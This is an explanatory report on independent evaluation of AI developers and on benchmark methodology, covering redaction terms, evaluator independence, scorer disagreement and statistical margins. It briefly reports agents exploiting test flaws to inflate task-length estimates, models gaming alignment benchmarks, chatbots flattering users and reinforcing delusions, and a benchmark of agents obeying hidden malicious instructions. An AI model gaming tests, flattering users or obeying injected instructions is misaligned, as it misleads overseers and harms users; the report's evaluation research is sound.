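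Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employee might have shared something that no evaluator needed, or a company might have used a confidentiality rule against someone it found inconvenient. Either way, other staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out.

### Why companies hold things back

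Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Details of how a company confines its agents could help someone attack it, and an intruder could get in using a remote tester's stolen login. Embedding can reduce these risks, because evaluators can work on company machines in the company's building and take little away. Customer privacy is a separate reason to limit access, because logs of real use may contain medical worries, legal disputes or another company's code, from people who never agreed to let an outside researcher read them.

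Trade secrets cause most of the friction. An evaluator who sits among engineers may overhear plans or pick up unwritten know-how, and then take a job with a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from serving at two laboratories at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They add that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators might leak less know-how than a company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

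Developers also fear embarrassment and legal trouble. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI company could likewise have to give an evaluator's notes to people suing it. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept the risk of bad news, since the purpose of an assessment is to find it. They are right, and this is a reason not to allow embarrassment as grounds for redaction.

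### Who decides what the public reads

In public, both companies endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In private, according to two people whom Reuters did not name, both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The terms that emerged are better than that suggests:

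| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, with no veto over a report | The right to publish its risk assessments |
| All four assessors at OpenAI | Redact confidential information and request a delay | The right to publish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, in addition | Keep results about internal-only models out of the public report | The right to say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and to send the full findings to a board committee |

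A company can keep the most important material private even without a veto over its evaluator. Anthropic had no veto over METR, which drew press coverage, including Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster, a reason that applies to much of an assessment about research speed.

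METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reader of the October assessment therefore knows that most of the best evidence is missing and can treat the conclusions as METR's judgement. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the researchers could state that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. If METR had not had the right to disclose redactions, the two reports might have looked equally well supported. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

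Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is more worrying because it effectively blocks publication of an entire class of results. If Transluce's staff find something alarming in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, the finding will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. Some delay may be sensible while a company fixes a flaw, but embedded assessment is supposed to cover models in internal use, which nobody else outside the company can test.

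Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control, and state when redactions are material to a conclusion. But they also mention a clause that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before publication, as one way to manage its legal risk. If the developer could withdraw after seeing a draft, it would in effect have a veto over the report.

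### Pressures on the evaluator

Money is the most familiar threat to independence. Like METR, Transluce accepts free computing for its pilot but no payment. Anthropic will pay Accenture, however, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic's announcement of the partnership called pooled or government funding a better arrangement. In that announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. An evaluator on a contract that large could be compromised without falsifying anything, because it can choose less demanding questions.

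Short deadlines also tend to favour the developer. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR warned that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Testers rarely get a model to show its full ability on the first try, so a rushed capability test is likely to make it look weaker, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

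Confidentiality can weaken the evaluator's own quality control. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer and makes it more likely to share again, but most of METR's staff can't question the work.

Friendships with a developer's staff can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The comparison is a little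 unfair to a young field in which few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another, but that shortage doesn't make evaluators with these ties independent.

Dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix than any of these. Gyges points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. This matters even if the developer never makes a threat, because evaluators who want to be invited back know that the developer decides. Charnock and colleagues add that when a company decides case by case whether to host an assessment, it may agree mainly when it expects good results.

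Some evidence suggests that METR was not captured. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and announced that the company had removed much of its best evidence. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that its host should stop.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published an open letter in September 2026 that tries to deal with these pressures. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

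- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. A company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
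- Companies should not retaliate, in court or by cutting off funding, when findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The OpenAI agreements do well on the second condition, because they involve four organisations, but poorly on the fifth. On the third, Transluce's terms let OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which is much broader than critical interests. Accenture may not meet the first condition, because its main business includes helping companies deploy AI.

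The forum had already published a more formal standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. METR and SecureBio were among its early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared checklist lets outsiders look for the same disclosures in every report instead of guessing what an evaluator left out.

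Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 gives a false impression of independence. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is also lenient about family and friends, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, takes money from a charity belonging to the company's investor, and receives a generous job offer from the company during the assessment.

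Most of these gaps look easy to close. American law already bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised, and OpenAI's own protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. His other objection, that an evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access, is harder to resolve. Evaluators can't remove that pressure by writing better rules for themselves, because the developer still decides who gets access. This is one reason the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an outside body to accredit and fund evaluators.

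### Access is not evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator with good access could produce a worthless report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and asks how to make the results of access useful. Months of meetings may convince an evaluator that a company's staff are careful, but their monitoring system can still fail to work. Evidence comes from a test the company could have failed, with a record that somebody else can check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about Anthropic's arrangement when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

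Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is sceptical of describing assessments of the risk of losing control of AI as verifying or auditing. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way of checking it. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because a field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements. Other researchers would most need to see the evidence when its meaning is unclear, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

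## Running a benchmark and scoring the answers

Other people can check the evidence from a benchmark run only if the evaluator records the many decisions that the headline score doesn't show. Two guides from 2026 describe current practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the government institutes completed in July, explains to outside evaluators how to conduct an automated run. It mostly covers capability tests and leaves out red-teaming, agents and tests of a model's tendencies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) does cover agents and safeguards. The two guides largely agree, which is reassuring because OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models.

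### Fixing the version

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on common Google searches about candidates and voting rules. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

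According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) describe a similar test they ran in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. They reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the consumer products' election safeguards.

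Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the chat product and the closest matching developer interface. They asked each question five times, always in a fresh browser and a new chat, and sent it through the two routes within seconds of each other. The models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface, and their answers were slightly more consistent there. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

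The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat product through the developer interface by adding standing instructions circulated online and varying the settings. This changed some results but didn't reliably close the gap. Companies don't generally reveal exactly which model the chat product uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different models.

The difference can be much larger for a particular behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories over 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as in the chat product. The chat product referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Each model had only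 14 conversations per route, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from one route apply to the other. The researchers also found that a model's behaviour through the developer interface completely reversed within two months, under the same model name.

These findings don't settle the argument about Claude. An average gap of 3.4 points is far too small to explain why Claude did so much worse than ChatGPT, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the consumer products did worse. But those researchers turned web search off where they could, and good answers about this year's voting rules depend on it. A missing election safeguard could also have a larger effect than the average gap. The best evidence would be Claude's scores from both routes on the same questions and the same days.

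An evaluator should record the product, the subscription plan, the date, the location, the state of the account and whether web search was on. States United's *AI and Elections* specifies a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing window, and Google's AI through an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. A reader can then see which kind of voter each result might apply to.

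### Settings, effort and repeated answers

A developer interface has settings that chatbot users rarely see. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. Reasoning effort controls how much work a model does before it answers, and raising it usually improves the score but costs more. The International Network wants evaluators to report both settings and name the company that hosts the model, because two hosts can run the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on text length. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary from run to run, partly because of how hosts group customers' requests.

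An agent's score also depends on the software around the model, which evaluators call a harness or scaffold. It gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and may retry the ones that fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts. The score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the agent can use. When AISI raised the limit on a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so a score from such a run is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

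The right setup depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, the evaluator should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable attacker would plausibly have. A fair comparison of two models requires the same tasks, tools, scoring and budget for both, even if neither then performs at its best. OpenAI suggests its own coding agent, Codex, as a possible shared harness for such comparisons. Codex could favour OpenAI's models, so a careful evaluator would repeat the comparison with another developer's harness.

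Evaluators often adjust the wording of prompts until a model attempts the task as intended. If they try 20 wordings on the same items and report the best score, part of that score will be due to luck. The International Network therefore suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. Nobody should look at that last group until the setup is final. This is good practice, but it would leave only about 100 items in a 400-item benchmark for the reported score.

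The evaluator then sends each item several times and must decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply to a question 30% of the time, and the evaluator asks it five times. On average, 30% of the replies will be unsafe. If one unsafe reply is enough to fail the item, the chatbot will fail it 83% of the time, because 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. If failure requires a majority of unsafe replies, it will fail only 16% of the time. The average is appropriate for ordinary use, while failing an item on one unsafe reply makes sense if the concern is a user who can keep asking.

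The evaluator should do a small trial run first, to catch broken code before paying for the full run. After the full run, the evaluator should keep every input and reply, the settings, the exact version of the code, and whatever the scorer received and returned. Anyone who distrusts the scorer can then score the saved replies again without paying for another run.

### Answer format and surrounding software

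Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can mark the answers easily, but users seldom give a chatbot options to choose from. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined how much the answer format and the software around the model (the scaffold) affect results. The main experiment tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the plan in advance.

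Two of the scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

The answer format seems to be part of the explanation. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had option labels when they entered that step, but at most five inputs at any one position after it still had them. The model therefore answered an open question, and the final step turned its answers back into a choice.

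Gringras then compared the two formats on identical questions. Open answers scored 4.8 points safer on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points safer on sycophancy, while multiple choice scored 9.2 points higher on a test of general knowledge. The gap between formats reflects the whole procedure, because a program extracted the chosen option in multiple choice and an AI model judged the open answers. It therefore doesn't show that removing the options makes a model less biased.

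The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that plans to use a model inside this kind of software has to test its own setup, because it can't just subtract 7.3 points from the published score.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score that combined all four benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to tell whether such a score is useless or very good, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it. A weakness of the study is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 and then used it to test Opus 4.6. The map-reduce result held when Gringras excluded that model.

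### Choosing a scorer

Free text is much harder to mark than multiple choice. The simplest method is to count an answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, such as "I can't help with that". But a model can apologise and then supply the dangerous instructions, or decline in words that aren't on the list. Gringras found that a keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

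An AI scorer can read the whole reply and costs far less than a human scorer, but it can have strange weaknesses. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted an AI scorer's preferences by up to 98%.

Human markers aren't a perfect standard either. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants marked every turn of the conversations, and the correlation between their marks was only 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, the AI scorer, than with the other assistant. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5, though all three could have missed the same things. The main findings were the same whichever scorer the researchers used.

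The International Network recommends checking an AI scorer against human marks on a representative sample, and considering more than one scorer. It also warns that evaluators who want to automate scoring can drift towards testing whatever a machine can mark easily. For example, checking whether a reply to a distressed user contains a crisis line's number is much easier than checking whether the reply would have calmed the user down.

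### Five sets of questions and five scorers

Different benchmarks often rate the same model's safety differently. To find out whether the questions or the scorers cause this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell analyzed both in five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories of harm from large AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect their ratings to be similar.

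The researchers put all five sets of questions to 13 open models: four standard models, three that other people had altered to stop them refusing, and six that people had trained further, some for a field such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each question once. All five scorers marked the same saved replies, giving 25 combinations of question set and scorer, so differences between scorers on the same questions can't come from chance variation in the replies.

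The replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how much the scorer can matter:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks a usage policy | about 0.29 |
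| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

A journalist could truthfully report that these models gave unsafe replies either 97% or 12% of the time. StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the spread from 0.29 to 0.45 comes from their instructions, scales and cut-offs. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also classified nearly every reply to the other benchmarks' questions as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it when they compared models because it couldn't distinguish between them.

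Unsafe rates varied more when the scorer changed and the questions stayed fixed (a median standard deviation of 0.155) than when the questions changed and the scorer stayed fixed (0.099). The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. That is a small sample, and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.05, the conventional cutoff for significance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

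Scorers with strict, explicit rules gave steadier results. JailbreakBench's scorer varied least when the questions changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, and StrongREJECT's varied most, at 0.142. But a steady scorer can still be wrong. For example, one that requires specific harmful details will consistently mark a reply as safe if it encourages self-harm without explaining how. HarmEval's questions caused the most disagreement between scorers. An automatic filter had selected them for highly toxic wording, but a toxic question doesn't always lead to a clearly dangerous answer.

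The choice of benchmark also changed the order of the models, mostly in the middle. Gemma-2 always finished among the three safest, and two of the altered models always finished among the four least safe, but a model for financial work ranged over nine of the 13 positions. This limits how useful the rankings are, because buyers are more likely to be choosing between models in the middle, and hardly anyone needs a benchmark to distinguish a standard model from one altered to stop refusing.

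Khan and Hadfield-Menell then looked at each kind of harm separately. Two benchmarks that measure privacy risks should rank the models similarly on privacy. Their privacy rankings should also resemble each other more than either resembles its own benchmark's ranking on, say, fraud. The table gives the average correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

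| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
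| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass the test, all by small margins. The next three narrowly fail. For the last three, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm it is labelled as measuring. Many of the disputed replies were borderline. For example, when a model explained how data breaches expose private information, some scorers objected to the explanation, while others would have objected only to usable instructions.

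This part of the study was exploratory. The researchers matched the harms by their labels, so "privacy" may mean different things in two benchmarks. Whether the items in one benchmark all measure the same property is a separate problem. The four standard models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the results may differ for frontier models. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from a single benchmark that one model is safer than another on privacy. Checking with a second scorer takes little extra work, since it can mark the replies already on file.

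### Checking a sample by hand

Automatic scoring can miss failures that are obvious to someone who reads the transcript. METR estimates how long a task an agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measuring length by the time a person would need. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them.

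Reviewers should also look for items with a wrong reference answer, missing files, refusals that hide what a model can do, and signs that the agent found the solution online. If an item is broken, the evaluator should report how many answers it affected and how the score changed.

The scoring errors a review can find depend on which answers the reviewers read. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 marks and agreed with 98.7% of them. For most of their benchmarks, though, they read only answers that the scorer had marked wrong or couldn't interpret. There, they could find answers that should have passed but not those that passed by mistake, while a random sample of all answers can include both.

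When failures are rare, an AI scorer can agree with human markers on almost every reply and still greatly overstate the number of failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe. The scorer catches all 100 but also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe replies, which adds 198. It agrees with a perfect human marker 98% of the time, yet it flags 298 replies as unsafe, nearly three times the true number.

The evaluator can correct for this by having people mark a random sample. In the example, the AI scorer reports an unsafe rate of about 3%. If people mark 500 replies and find that the scorer overstates the rate by 2 points, the corrected estimate is about 1%. This is a simple version of prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network recommends. With 500 replies, however, the correction would have a margin of error of a little over one point either way, so people would need to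 mark many more to estimate a 1% failure rate precisely.

In their election test, de la Fuente and colleagues used an AI model to score the 600 replies to misleading questions, and checked 5% of them (30 replies) by hand. They put the model's scoring accuracy at between 92% and 100%, but with so few replies checked, the true accuracy could fall outside that range.

### How much could be chance

Suppose a model passes 268 of 400 items, or 67%. If the items are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.67 × 0.33/400), or about 2.35 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 72%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals calculated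 this way would contain the true pass rate.

Another model scores 70%, three points more than the first. If the two scores come from separate sets of items, the margin for the difference is about 6.4 points, so the lead may well be chance. When both models answer the same items, the evaluator can get a smaller margin by looking only at the items on which they disagree. If the second model alone passes 21 items and the first alone passes 9, the lead is still three points, but the margin is only 2.7. If the numbers are 56 and 44, the lead is the same and the margin is 4.9. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish the results item by item.

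Real comparisons are often this close. De la Fuente and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89.3% of ordinary English questions about voting, against 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 150 questions once. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the 5.3-point lead has a margin of error of about 7.7 points, so the test doesn't firmly establish which model was better. GPT-5.5's lead of more than 20 points over xAI's Grok 4.3 is far too large to dismiss this way. De la Fuente and colleagues call the differences between models indicative rather than exact.

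Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With the 100 items left over after tuning, the margin on a 67% score would be about 9.2 points.

Repeating the same questions reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. With N questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is (B + W/K)/N, where B is the variation between questions, which differ in difficulty, and W is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. Extra answers reduce only W/K. In the example of 400 questions, B and W add up to 0.221. If B is 0.15, asking every question five times reduces the margin from 4.6 points to 4.0, while asking 2,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 2.1.

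All these margins of error account only for chance. They would be just as narrow if the scorer were very inaccurate or the evaluator had tested the wrong version of the product.

A perfect score also needs a confidence interval. Suppose a chatbot produces no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A rate just under 1% could still mean thousands of bad answers a day in a popular product. For larger tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

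The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same question usually aren't. The plan for testing how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers called for 200 conversations, each run three times, and a failure rate of no more than 1%. Even 600 runs without a failure might not show that the chatbot meets that limit. If it tends to handle a given conversation the same way each time, the 600 runs give little more information than 200 trials, and would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the evaluator would need about 30,000 different conversations without a failure, which is too many for a team of clinicians to mark by hand.

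## Checking that a score means what its name says

A benchmark can give nearly the same result every time and still measure something other than the property in its name. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that property. Anyone with the item-by-item results can check for several common validity problems, often without rerunning a model.

### Several behaviours in one score

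Stanford's HELM Safety suite averages results from five datasets. Four of them contain harmful prompts that a model should refuse, so a reader might think a high score on these reflects a single property, a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation on the published results for 81 models.

Only one of the four datasets, HarmBench, was useful for this. On the other three, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such a benchmark, which evaluators call saturated, can still identify an unusually weak model, but it can't rank the rest. Including it in an average also shrinks the differences found on other benchmarks. If two models are 20 points apart on HarmBench and level on everything else, their averages over five datasets differ by only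 4 points.

HarmBench had an average pass rate of 67%. The audit used 398 of its items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 with a longer context, and 100 for copyrighted text. Two AI models had scored every reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

They then applied item response theory, a method from exam research. It uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how strong each test-taker is and how hard each item is. In a common version, the probability that model i passes item j is

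P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the difficulty of the item, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When θᵢ equals bⱼ, the model has a 50% chance of passing. When aⱼ is 1 and θᵢ is two units above bⱼ, the chance is 88%.

If HarmBench measures one property, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict that model's results. To test this, the researchers compared a version with one θ per model to a version with three, one for each kind of request. They hid a random fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest, and checked which predicted the hidden results better. They did this five times.

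The predictions were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Predicting a 90% chance that a model will pass gives a penalty of 0.11 if it passes and 2.30 if it fails, while predicting 50% every time gives a score of 0.69.

The three-part version did better than the best one-property version all five times, with a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322. This means the three-part version typically gave the true result a probability of about 77%, compared with about 72% for the one-property version. A seven-part version, based on HarmBench's own categories of harm, did almost the same as the three-part one (0.255). So one property isn't enough, but the data don't show how many there are.

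The copyright items are probably the main reason. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, so a model that never did can pass without refusing anything. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, separating direct requests from contextual ones still improved the predictions every time, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. There is therefore a strong case for taking copyright out of the score, but a much weaker one for splitting up the rest.

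Mixing behaviours in one score can also make companies look misleadingly different. If the score measured one property, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall strength should pass any given item about equally often, but on 13 items they didn't. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. That may be because the single score had combined unlike behaviours, but the finer matching could also have removed real differences between the companies. The audit can't establish which explanation is right because it covered only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, many of them closely related.

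The results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, which uses two AI scorers, and might differ under the benchmark's original scoring. Google, which makes its own models, funded the work and employs three of the researchers, but the data and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse requests for malware should ask for its score on direct requests and ignore its score on song lyrics.

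### Scoring rules that reward no judgement

One of the easiest checks on a benchmark is to calculate the score a system would get by giving the same answer every time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe.

R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches. The formula is

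F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, which gives the program an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, yet its F1 was only 0.012 higher than the program's.

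F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. This is a serious flaw in a test of safety monitors, because staff would soon ignore a monitor that flagged everything. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct labels among unsafe records and the share among safe ones, so it correctly gives a monitor that labels every record the same way a score of 0.5. Technical papers have described this weakness of F1 since at least 2014, so a benchmark builder could have avoided it.

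Other scoring rules reward different behaviors that don't show what the score is meant to measure. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) point out that a model which declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Few benchmark builders volunteer this kind of information, and more should.

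### Benchmarks that disagree

Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Wang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on 18 models, comparing R-Judge and AgentHarm with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The table shows the scores of four of these models, where 1 is the safest possible score.

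| Model | Safe records recognised (R-Judge) | Hidden instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful work not completed (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last at recognising safe records. AgentHarm's score doesn't show how much of this small model's result came from refusing the harmful tasks and how much came from being bad at them.

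These benchmarks can disagree and still be valid, because they test different behaviours. Their scorers also differ, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that this alone can change a ranking. It would be a mistake to choose a model for an agent by treating just one of these scores as a measure of "safety".

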